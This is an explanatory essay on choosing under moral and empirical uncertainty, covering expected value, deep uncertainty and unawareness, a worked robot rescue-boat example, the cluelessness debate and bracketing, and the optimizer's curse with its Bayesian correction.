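# Deciding under moral uncertainty when the consequences are poorly modelled

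## The decision and the ways it can be uncertain

Decision-making under moral uncertainty, a subject on the border between ethics and decision theory, concerns people and machines that have to act before anyone has settled which moral principles are correct. They rarely know what their actions will lead to either. The usual method scores every option and chooses the one with the highest score. This works well enough when the scores rest on a sound model of the consequences. When the model is bad, the highest score may only reflect the largest error in the scoring, a one-in-a-million possibility may outweigh everything else, and a robot may find no action acceptable and do nothing.

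The moral half of the problem is old. In the seventeenth century the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, held that one should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents would allow an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, and more followed after Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). The field is still small. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord counted one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length in their survey of the field in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

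### The parts of a decision

Decision theorists break a choice into options, states and outcomes. An option is something the chooser can do. A state is a way the world might be, outside the chooser's control, that affects how things turn out. An outcome is what results from one option in one state. Each outcome then gets a probability, which measures how likely it is, and a value, which measures how good it is. The expected value of an option A is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

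EV(A) = P(O₁ given A) × V(O₁) + P(O₂ given A) × V(O₂) + …

Most philosophers and economists call the same sum "expected utility", and the standard advice is to choose an option that maximizes it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected value with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking it therefore has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the values are instead 4 for taking the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free and dry, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The chooser therefore has to say how much better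 one outcome is than another, not just rank them. The zero point and the unit can be chosen for convenience, because adding 100 to every value, or doubling them all, never changes which option comes first.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, mention two arguments for ranking options by expected value instead of by, say, their worst case. The first is that if the same choice comes up many times, and the results do not influence one another, the average result will almost surely settle close to the expected value. This argument should be more persuasive to an insurer than to someone who will face the choice once. The second, more prominent argument is a theorem that anyone whose ranking of options meets certain consistency conditions ranks them as if by expected value. One condition is that a person who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Other conditions are easier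 to doubt, such as continuity, which implies that a very slight change in the probabilities cannot make a forbidden option permissible. People who believe in infinite values typically have to reject continuity.

The theorem proves only that some scale of values fits the ranking. Anyone who counts saving ten lives as worth exactly twice as much as saving five is making the further assumption that risk as such does not matter.

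It is also hard in practice to know where to stop listing. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean and draws up a table with two states, a seaworthy boat and an unseaworthy one. She calls the table hopelessly underspecified, since she would also care whether her money lasted the year. A table that covered everything relevant would be far too large to use, so the philosopher James Joyce allows people to work with a coarse one, to the extent that they have good reason to believe the full table would give the same answer. This condition is sensible but demanding, because someone who has only the coarse table must judge whether the missing parts would change the answer.

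### Choosing an option that cannot be the best

A person who knew everything would pick the option with the best outcome, but a person who does not should not always pick the option most likely to have the best outcome. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) gives the standard example. Jill, a doctor, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

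The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy values a complete cure in this case at +100, partial relief at +90 and death at −100. Drugs B and C are equally likely to be the cure, and the calculation treats relief from drug A as certain.

- Drug A: 90
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Drug C: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0

Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that either B or C would be better for John. The rule "pick what is most likely to be best" would have her choose between B and C, with an even chance of killing him, to treat a rash. The rule ignores the size of the mistakes. A falls short of the best result by 10, while a wrong guess between B and C falls short of it by 200. With the other values fixed, A would still be the right choice if partial relief were worth less than 90, as long as it was worth more than 0.

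"Ought" has more than one sense here. In the objective sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is in fact the cure. But she cannot follow that advice, and we would blame her for prescribing B even if it turned out to be the cure. In the sense that takes her uncertainty into account, she ought to prescribe A. This second sense can be based on either the probabilities Jill actually believes or the ones her evidence supports. The two usually agree, but if Jill had misread the literature and felt sure that B was the cure, B would be right relative to her beliefs while A would still be right relative to her evidence.

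Expected value can serve as a standard of rightness, which determines which option was right, or as a procedure for reaching a choice. R. Eugene Bales drew this distinction in 1971. Thoma points out that expected value might be a good standard but a bad procedure if most people calculate it poorly and do better with simpler rules. For example, a harbour pilot who follows the rule "never take the channel at low water" may make choices with higher expected value than a colleague who tries to calculate it on every trip.

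Some utilitarians (who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences) combine the roles differently. They keep the actually best outcome as the standard and use expected value only as the procedure, to answer the complaint that nobody can follow the standard. Fred Feldman's *Actual Utility, The Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006) casts doubt on that answer. The procedure may also be hard to follow. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a decision theorist who posts as Jobst wrote out the standard recipe for the simplest situation, with one agent, an agreed model and no moral doubt, and it has thirteen steps. One step is to identify all possible outcomes, and Jobst concedes that there may be infinitely many.

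The distinction is concrete for a machine. Engineers build the procedure and need a standard for judging what it does. A machine can follow every step correctly and still choose wrongly by the evidence-relative standard if someone gave it a probability that the evidence did not support.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Jill's uncertainty is unusually limited. She knows the possible outcomes, can put a probability on each, and has no doubt that killing John would be much worse than leaving him with a rash. Other decision-makers lack one or more of these kinds of knowledge.

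Under known risk, a decision-maker does not know which outcome will occur but knows the probability of each. A gambler rolling a fair die, for example, knows that a six has a probability of one in six, and more thought about the die will not improve on that figure. Expected value is best suited to such cases. Steele and Stefánsson caution that few of life's gambles have probabilities as well known as those of roulette or dice.

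Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not support a single probability for each outcome. Suppose a water company must decide how large a reservoir to build for the 2070s. Rainfall then will depend on emissions, the climate's response to them and local weather patterns, and competent hydrologists with the same data may give quite different probabilities of a ten-year drought. If the company chooses 0.2 as a compromise, that number enters the formula in the same way as a 0.2 based on a long record of similar cases. One response is to keep the whole set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open, but the company then needs a further rule for making a decision with that set.

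*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, uses "deep uncertainty" for three situations, in which experts or interested parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. This report uses the term for the first two only, and only where they leave the probabilities open, because doubts about value can be of a different kind. Thoma notes another set of labels, in which "uncertainty" implies that the chooser can still judge probabilities subjectively and "ignorance" implies that she cannot.

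Unawareness is failing to think of a possible outcome. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who wants to remove prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or carry on uprooting it by hand. Her table has two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. If she gives the first a probability of 0.9, she must give the second 0.1, because the two must add up to 1. She has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The example follows a real release in Australia in the 1920s that turned out well, though several other pest controls imported there did not.

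Being unaware of an outcome is different from thinking it very improbable. A chooser who gives a disaster one chance in a million can multiply that probability by how bad the disaster would be. A disaster she has not thought of is missing from the table, and because the listed probabilities already add up to 1, she cannot tell from the arithmetic that anything is missing. Sometimes people are unaware of a possibility because of the limits of the science of their day, as with the early industrialists, who took no account of a greenhouse effect. Steele and Stefánsson also count absent-mindedness as a cause of unawareness. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could work it into the decision as things stand, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further.

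Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles, and it can remain even when all the relevant facts are known. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the money would do in either case, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

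Credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, in a moral theory or a factual claim. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, expressed as a number where the theory allows one. It can reflect more than consequences, such as a theory's view that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a moral version of Jackson's case in these terms. Another doctor, Susan, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. If Anne gets all of it, she survives at a welfare of 50 and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets all of it, she recovers fully, at 100, and Anne dies. If Susan splits it, both live at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The three options are worth 50, 0 and 49 on the first view and 50, 100 and 98 on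 the second, so their averages are 50, 50 and 73.5. Splitting the vial has the highest average by a wide margin, even though it is slightly wrong on both views.

### Combining factual and moral doubt

Susan knows what the drug will do, but most people in her position would have to combine moral and empirical uncertainty in one calculation. The essay *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* explains how to do this. For each possible outcome of an option and each moral theory, the decision-maker multiplies the probability of the outcome, its choiceworthiness on that theory, and their credence in the theory. They then add up the products for each option. Philosophers call the rule of choosing the option with the highest total "maximising expected choiceworthiness".

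In the essay's example, Devon is choosing between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has a credence of 0.25 in a theory on which the harm to fish counts as −100, and 0.75 in one on which it counts as nothing. Both theories value his enjoyment of a very good meal at 10. He thinks the fish curry has an 80 per cent chance of causing the harm and a 95 per cent chance of being that good, so its expected value is 0.8 × (−100) × 0.25 + 0.95 × 10, or −10.5. He puts the same chances at 10 and 50 per cent for the tofu curry, which gives it an expected value of 2.5. Devon should therefore have the tofu, even though he thinks fish probably don't matter, with odds of three to one.

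Ittay Nissan-Rozen argued in 2015 that one cannot plausibly take both moral and factual uncertainty into account at the same time. MacAskill and colleagues, who mostly leave factual uncertainty aside for simplicity, reply that his argument needs a principle of dominance. They argue that someone unsure how cautious morality requires her to be should not find that principle plausible.

### The rescue boat

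The same sum applies to a robot that has to act on behalf of other people. In an invented case, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, a robot rescue boat with one passenger aboard is called to five people in the water. It can take a fast channel. If the channel is clear, the boat saves all five, but if it is blocked, the boat saves nobody and the passenger dies. It can take a slow route and arrive in time to save three, unless there is an accident on the way, in which case it saves nobody and the passenger dies. Or it can wait, which saves nobody but keeps the passenger safe.

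In the boat's model, the probability of a blocked channel is b = 0.10 and the probability of an accident on the slow route is q = 0.01. The designers have a credence of 0.5 in each of two moral views. On the equal-weight view, every life lost counts as 1, regardless of who dies or how. On the other view, a passenger killed by the boat counts as 20, because killing someone is worse than failing to rescue someone. Weights like this are a normal way to express such a view in numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a constraint against killing that gives way only when 1,000 or more lives are at stake, and models it by making a killing 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, a much larger weight than 20.

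| Option | What happens | Probability | Equal-weight view | View with killing at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Channel clear, five saved | 1 − b = 0.90 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | Channel blocked, passenger dies | b = 0.10 | −1 | −20 |
| Slow | No accident, three saved | 1 − q = 0.99 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow | Accident, passenger dies | q = 0.01 | −1 | −20 |
| Wait | None saved, passenger safe | 1 | 0 | 0 |

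On the equal-weight view, the fast channel is much better than the slow route. The fast channel is worth 5 × (1 − b) − 1 × b = 5 − 6b, or 4.40, and the slow route is worth 3 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 3 − 4q, or 2.96.

If a killing is weighted at 20, the fast channel is worth 5 × (1 − b) − 20 × b = 5 − 25b, or 2.50, and the slow route is worth 3 × (1 − q) − 20 × q = 3 − 23q, or 2.77. The slow route is now better. Since the better route differs between the two views, the designers cannot satisfy both.

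Since the credences are equal, the last step is a plain average of the two results for each option:

- Fast: ½ (5 − 6b) + ½ (5 − 25b) = 5 − 15.5b = 3.45
- Slow: ½ (3 − 4q) + ½ (3 − 23q) = 3 − 13.5q = 2.865, or about 2.87
- Wait: 0

The boat takes the fast channel because the equal-weight view favours fast by 1.44, while the rival view favours slow by only 0.27, and at equal credence the larger margin decides. This comparison makes sense only if a point on one view is worth the same as a point on the other. The calculation assumes this for now, although philosophers dispute whether moral theories in general share a scale. It also assumes that each further life saved adds the same amount.

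Each percentage point added to b lowers the fast channel's score by 0.155, but the formula doesn't record where b's value of 0.10 came from. It could be a frequency from years of soundings, or as easily a guess about a channel that no one has surveyed since the last storm, in a model whose designers never thought of a third thing that could go wrong there.

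## Testing whether the probabilities can settle the choice

A probability can be wrong without making the decision wrong. If the rescue boat's designers put the chance of a blocked channel at 0.10 when the evidence supports 0.07, the boat takes the fast channel either way. Before trying to improve an estimate, it makes sense to work out how wrong it would have to be to change the choice.

### The break-even point

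The break-even point of an uncertain number is the value at which two options score the same. To find it for b, the probability of a blocked channel, the designers set the score of the fast channel equal to that of the slow route, which is 2.865 when q, the probability of an accident, is 0.01:

5 − 15.5b = 2.865

b = 2.135 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 0.138

The boat should take the fast channel if b is below 0.138 and the slow route if b is above it. The model's estimate of b is 0.10, so an underestimate of just under four percentage points is enough to reverse the choice. Waiting is never the best option, because the slow route scores well above zero whatever b is.

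The designers can do the same with the other inputs. While b stays at 0.10, no value of q could make the slow route better, because even with no risk of an accident the slow route would score only 3, compared with 3.45 for the fast channel. For the weight on killing the passenger to change the choice, it would have to rise from 20 to 33. Someone with a day to improve the model should therefore spend it on the channel.

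A longer log of past trips can settle the choice. If the channel was blocked on 10 of 100 logged trips, a standard 95 per cent interval for b runs from roughly 0.055 to 0.17, which includes the break-even point. If it was blocked on 100 of 1,000 trips, the interval narrows to between 0.083 and 0.12, and the fast channel is the better choice at every value in that range. Both calculations assume that the channel today resembles the channel in the log, which is doubtful if a storm has moved the sandbanks since.

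The fast channel is only slightly worse than the slow route just past the break-even point. At b = 0.15 the difference is 0.19, about a fifth of a life on the designers' scale, but at b = 0.30 it is about 2.5. The worrying values of b are therefore those far past the break-even point that nobody can rule out.

### Replacing one probability with a set

Suppose that after the storm the designers cannot defend any single value of b, but they can defend limits of 0.05 and 0.20. They can keep all the values in that range as a set of probabilities and calculate each route's expected value with each one. The slow route scores 2.865 throughout, while the fast channel falls from 4.225 when b is 0.05 to 1.90 when b is 0.20. Which route is better depends on the value of b, so the probabilities do not settle the choice. If the limits had been 0.05 and 0.13, the fast channel would have scored higher throughout,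 and the designers could have stopped arguing about b.

The score changes linearly with b, so checking the two ends of its range covers every member. If several probabilities vary independently, the designers check each combination of extremes.

Comparing the two routes' ranges of scores can mislead when the same conditions affect both. Suppose that rough water raises both risks. In calm water, b is 0.05 and q is 0.01, so the fast channel scores 4.225 and the slow route 2.865. In rough water, b is 0.15 and q is 0.10, and the scores fall to 2.675 and 1.65. The ranges overlap because the fast channel in rough water scores less than the slow route in calm water. But both routes face the same water, and the fast channel scores higher in either kind.

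When members of the set rank different options first, the designers need a further rule, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst case is best. Even if all the members rank the same option first, that result is only as reliable as the set, and the option with the highest estimate still tends to turn out worse than estimated.

### Effects too distant to foresee

The boat's table covers consequences only until the boat docks, but they continue after that. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) repeats a story from a priest, Max Tremmel. Johann Kühberger, Tremmel's predecessor as music director at Passau cathedral, told him that he had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a plainly good rescue had terrible results, and so did every earlier choice that helped put Kühberger on the riverbank.

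James Lenman turned this kind of worry into an objection to consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). If we judge acts by their consequences, we must count every consequence, however distant, but we can foresee only a small fraction of them. We would then be clueless, with no adequate basis for judging which option has the better consequences overall.

Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016) why remote effects don't fade "like the furthermost ripples on a pond", as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart suggested they might. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and those people delay others. Before long a couple conceives at a slightly different moment, from a different sperm, and so has a different child, and everything that child does is a consequence of the decision to stop and help.

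Some of the good and bad effects almost certainly cancel out, but the net effect can easily exceed the good of one safe crossing. Greaves compares the effects to a random walk, a series of equal steps that are each as likely to go up as down. The expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many effects leave a net effect about ten times as large. Greaves concludes that nobody can justifiably be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

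### Symmetrical and conflicting evidence

That conclusion is less damaging than it looks, because a chooser can compare expected values without knowing which act will turn out best. Jill, the doctor in Jackson's example, knew what to prescribe without knowing which drug was the cure. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past her. Greaves argues that for every story in which helping has that result, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past has it instead. If the chooser gives both stories the same probability, their effects on the difference in expected value cancel exactly, and the foreseeable effects decide the choice. Greaves calls such cases "simple cluelessness" and considers them harmless.

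Greaves's reply depends on a principle of indifference, by which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle, and its unrestricted form leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that a book's cover is a single colour. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of one half. If you divide them into ten colours, red gets one tenth. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted version. She argues that we still need a restricted version to give heads a probability of one half when we know nothing about a coin, and that statisticians need one to interpret a medical trial from a neutral starting point. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction.

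*Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, tries to avoid relying on the principle. On this view, saving a child has an expected value of one life, and a critic who only points to our ignorance has given no opposing reason.

An indifference principle stops working once somebody offers a reason to expect one act's unforeseeable effects to be better than another's. Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for choices in which there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of its rival, and no clear way to weigh them up. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. The usual estimates of its value count the young children it saves. But saving children also affects the size of the population,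 partly because they grow up and have children and partly because parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Some studies that Mogensen cites find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, and others find that it falls short. A larger population may put more strain on the natural world, or it may produce more inventors. The indifference principle doesn't apply here because the arguments for overpopulation and underpopulation are not symmetrical.

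It is unclear how many choices are symmetrical enough for Greaves's reply to apply. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the milder point that the reply may not help much if true symmetry is rare. Even the rescue boat case may not be symmetrical enough, since the designers expect the fast channel to leave more people alive, which also affects population. Greaves notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure as her charity example. Most people make such choices without paralysis. She infers that either worried donors give too much weight to the arbitrariness of their choice, or their unease has some source other than conflicting reasons.

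### When almost everything is permissible

Mogensen reaches an uncomfortable result by comparing the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which gives seriously ill children a special experience, such as a day as Batman's sidekick. An average wish costs about $7,500. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a young child's life with bed nets cost about $4,500. Judged by direct effects alone, the Against Malaria Foundation clearly does more good per dollar.

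But the direct effects may be a tiny part of the total. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If bed nets change population, technology or the environment at all, they presumably change that risk slightly, and nobody knows in which direction. Mogensen therefore thinks that a reasonable set of probabilities will include at least one member on which the wish has the higher expected value. He then applies the maximality rule, which permits an option unless another does better on every member of the set. The rule permits giving to either charity. He expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities, and doubts that projects aimed at the far future would avoid it.

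*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses invented numbers for the case. The nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability of running out is 0.3 after a gift to Make-A-Wish, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after a gift of nets. The wish has an expected value of 6, while the nets have one between 15 and −60. The two gifts are equally good if the probability after a gift of nets is 0.36, only six percentage points higher than after a gift to Make-A-Wish. No single donation could change the risk by anything like that much. In a realistic version, the change would be tiny and the stakes correspondingly huge.

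Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the set must be wide enough to include probabilities that make the wish the better choice. Philosophers have no settled account of which probabilities a body of evidence allows, so he relies on the reader's sense that the evidence is poor. He also does not insist that maximality is correct. He is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations of effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their resources) are true, but cannot find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

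### One number, or one policy

The most direct reply is to reject the set of probabilities and insist on a single one. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) describes this as running the numbers, which means estimating the total value of each option, including its long-term effects, and picking the best. Greaves allows that this may turn out to be the right answer, while Mogensen calls it naive.

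Using a precise credence has the advantage of always giving an answer. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) launched an essay contest on the subject, and a forum user called Arepo defended this approach in the comments. Anthony DiGiovanni, the researcher whose work had prompted the contest, objected that picking one precise credence over many others for no reason is arbitrary. Arepo answered that precise estimates have a good record in short-term decisions, and that long-term decisions are not different in principle.

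An arbitrary choice among defensible probabilities doesn't affect the decision if they all lie on the same side of the break-even point. In the charity example, though, a donor who settles on 0.35 should buy nets and a donor who settles on 0.37 should pay for a wish, and neither can show that the other has made a mistake. Arepo's appeal to short-term success also needs some way to extend that success to long-term forecasts. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but no one will learn how a bed net affected the thirty-first century in time to correct their forecasts.

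Another reply is to judge policies instead of single acts. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we cannot trace the results of each act. This suits the boat case well, because a rescue service could adopt the policy "Take the slow route after a storm until someone has surveyed the channel", follow it for years and compare it with the alternative.

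The argument is strongest against accidental effects, such as which child a stranger conceives. Over many rescues these are as likely to be good as bad, so their average per rescue shrinks even though their total does not. Effects that lean in one direction don't average out in this way. If bed nets tend to raise the population, a policy of giving nets keeps raising it, and we can't learn from the repetition whether a larger population is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia also points out that we can use feedback to identify policies with good short-run results, but we get very little feedback on results that take centuries to appear.

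### Outcomes missing from the model

Everything so far assumes that the model lists the right outcomes. Suppose the wake of a boat at full speed could swamp the people it is meant to rescue, and none of the designers thought of this. Widening the limits on b would not help, because b has nothing to do with the wake.

The designers could add a catch-all outcome for whatever they have missed. Suppose they first add it only to the fast channel, with probability u and value v. The fast channel's score becomes 3.45 × (1 − u) + u × v. The slow route then scores higher if u exceeds about 0.044 when v is −10, or about 0.011 when v is −50. But the designers have nothing to compare these thresholds with. They would have to estimate the probability and value of something they cannot describe, and then do the same for the slow route.

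Steele and Stefánsson respond by lowering the standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that there may be norms relative to what a person is aware of, much as there are norms relative to her evidence, and that people can often follow them. The designers may have chosen well by such a norm, given the possibilities they knew about. This is a fair way to judge designers, but it gives no assurance about the wake.

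DiGiovanni reaches a much more drastic conclusion, that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one act to another. Other values, such as honesty or compassion, can still guide us. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) proposes a version of expected value that is deliberately imprecise to account for what we are unaware of. His later summary, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), argues from three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason either way. Third, our understanding of any act's total consequences is that coarse.

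Critics have attacked each premise. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a 2026 critique, denies that impartial reasons must rest on a prior estimate of total welfare. DiGiovanni reports MacAskill and Soares as saying that effects we are unaware of should cancel out in expectation, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. He replies that discovering one new effect should change our view of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. His reply counts against exact cancellation, but it does not show that the remaining imbalance is large.

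Ngo's objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that cognitively limited people are unaware of many things in ordinary life too, yet presumably they are not clueless about everything. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary life we understand the relevant mechanisms well or have succeeded in similar situations, whereas people trying to improve the far future keep finding considerations that reverse their conclusions. The contrast is reasonable, but "coarse enough" is a matter of degree, and DiGiovanni concedes that disagreement about this premise comes partly from intuitions that are hard to spell out.

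*Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Aldred, 2026) reports that the contest drew 76 essays. The judges withheld the largest prize, of up to $50,000, and had not significantly changed their minds, though two of the three were DiGiovanni and Mogensen. The winning essay argued that even a set of conflicting probability assignments can rule out some acts. If an act is not the best under any assignment in the set, then under standard assumptions some random mixture of other acts beats it under all of them. One judge objected that an act that isn't ruled out this way may be best under one assignment and terrible under another.

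Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, proposed replacing the yes-or-no test with a graded one. One of his formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected values and divides it by the sum of half the width of each range. For the boat, with b between 0.05 and 0.20, this gives (3.06 − 2.865) ÷ 1.16, or about 0.17 in favour of the fast channel. But if the designers raise the upper limit from 0.20 to 0.25, the result is about 0.12 in favour of the slow route. One of the judges had worried more generally that the edges of such sets are too fuzzy for the answer to guide anyone.

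### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues accept that we are often clueless about the total effect of a choice. They propose "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In the simpler version, which they call bottom-up, the chooser considers the people affected one at a time and drops everyone for whom the set of probabilities does not settle which option is better. In the charity example, this drops future generations and leaves the two children, so the nets are better by 10 to 1.

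The trouble is that dropping people one at a time can throw away something we know about them as a group. Kollin and colleagues give a case with three people and two possible states, whose probabilities are completely unknown:

| Option | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| B | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

Option B has the higher total whatever happens. But it is unsettled which option is better for the second person, and likewise for the third, so bottom-up bracketing ignores both and picks A because it gives the first person 1 point. The top-down version, which Kollin and colleagues prefer, avoids this by using the largest groups for whom the comparison is settled. Here that group is all three people, so the top-down version picks B.

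*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous contest entry, defends the simpler version by arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people and not from groups. What counts as an individual then matters, because different units can give different answers. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may serve better than persons, since our actions affect who will exist, and DiGiovanni leans towards moments of a person's life.

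Both versions can also produce cycles, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may set different people aside. Someone who followed such a ranking could make a series of trades that leaves everyone worse off. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first excluding any plan that the unbracketed comparison rules out at some step. They admit that their fix may fail to recommend gathering information even when doing so seems clearly worthwhile.

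Bracketing would favour causes with near-term benefits, if it gives any advice at all. DiGiovanni, a co-author of the proposal, is pessimistic that it does, because bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and bracketing doesn't make the balance between them any clearer. A comment on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, adds that unawareness may prevent the comparison even for the people who remain after bracketing.

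In the rescue boat case, bracketing can remove the distant descendants but not the doubt about the channel. For any b between 0.05 and 0.20, the slow route is safer for the passenger and the three swimmers it can reach in time, but only the fast channel gives the other two swimmers a chance. Because we know which route is better for each person, the bottom-up version drops none of them, and which route is better overall still depends on b. The top-down version gives no verdict either, because the five swimmers taken together do better with the fast channel, while the passenger and the three reachable swimmers do better with the slow route.

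## Correcting for the errors that maximising picks out

The fast channel has the highest score of the boat's three options, and that alone is a reason to suspect that its score is too high. An option can come first because it is good or because someone overestimated it, and the score doesn't show which. This effect occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial.

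### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose that each option has a true value, μ, which is the expected value someone would calculate with unlimited time and information. The chooser has only an estimate of it, V. The estimate is unbiased, so on average it equals μ. Let w be the option with the highest estimate, which the chooser picks, and let k be the option that is in fact best. Then:

average of V(w) ≥ average of V(k) = μ(k) ≥ average of μ(w)

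The winner, w, is the option with the highest estimate V, and k is the option with the highest true value μ. V(w) is therefore at least as high as V(k). The average of V(k) equals μ(k) because the estimates are unbiased, and μ(k) is at least as high as μ(w). So the winner's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value, and it is strictly higher if the errors ever put another option ahead of k. The estimate for any one option is still right on average, and the bias appears only when the chooser looks at whichever option ranked first.

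The disappointment grows with the number of options. Suppose the options all have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average, and with 30 by about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The excess grows slowly after that, to about 2.5 with 100 options and about 3.9 with 10,000.

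In those examples the chooser expects too much but loses nothing, since the options are equally good. Suppose instead that the true values of the 100 options also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest estimate averages about 3.5 above the mean. Half of the variance in the estimates is error, so the chosen option's true value averages only about 1.8 above the mean. That is less than the average of 2.5 for the best of the 100 options, but still much better than picking at random.

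The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring values are one standard deviation of error apart, the chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54. If they are two apart, the chooser finds the best option 92 per cent of the time and the overestimate falls to 0.21. The original paper gave overestimates of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

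Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some of the profit that theory predicted, but groups of six or seven lost money.

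The boat example has only three options, so maximising distorts the scores only mildly. But suppose the rescue service installs a route planner that scores 100 routes, all equally good. If each estimate of b comes from 100 logged trips, 10 of them blocked, its standard error is about 0.03, which makes the standard error of a route's score about 0.47 lives. The route with the highest score will then look about 1.2 lives better than it is, which is twice the fast channel's lead over the slow route.

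### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a piece of evidence. The estimates are unbiased for someone who already knows the true values, but the chooser knows the estimates and wants to infer the true values. For that she needs a prior, which is the distribution of true values she would expect before seeing any estimate. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and the errors are normal with standard deviation e, then Bayes' rule gives:

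corrected estimate = α × V + (1 − α) × m, where α = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

The noisier the estimate, the closer the corrected value is to the prior mean. In the example with 100 options, s and e are both 1, so α is one half. The correction cuts the winner's estimated value from 3.5 to 1.8, which is its true value on average.

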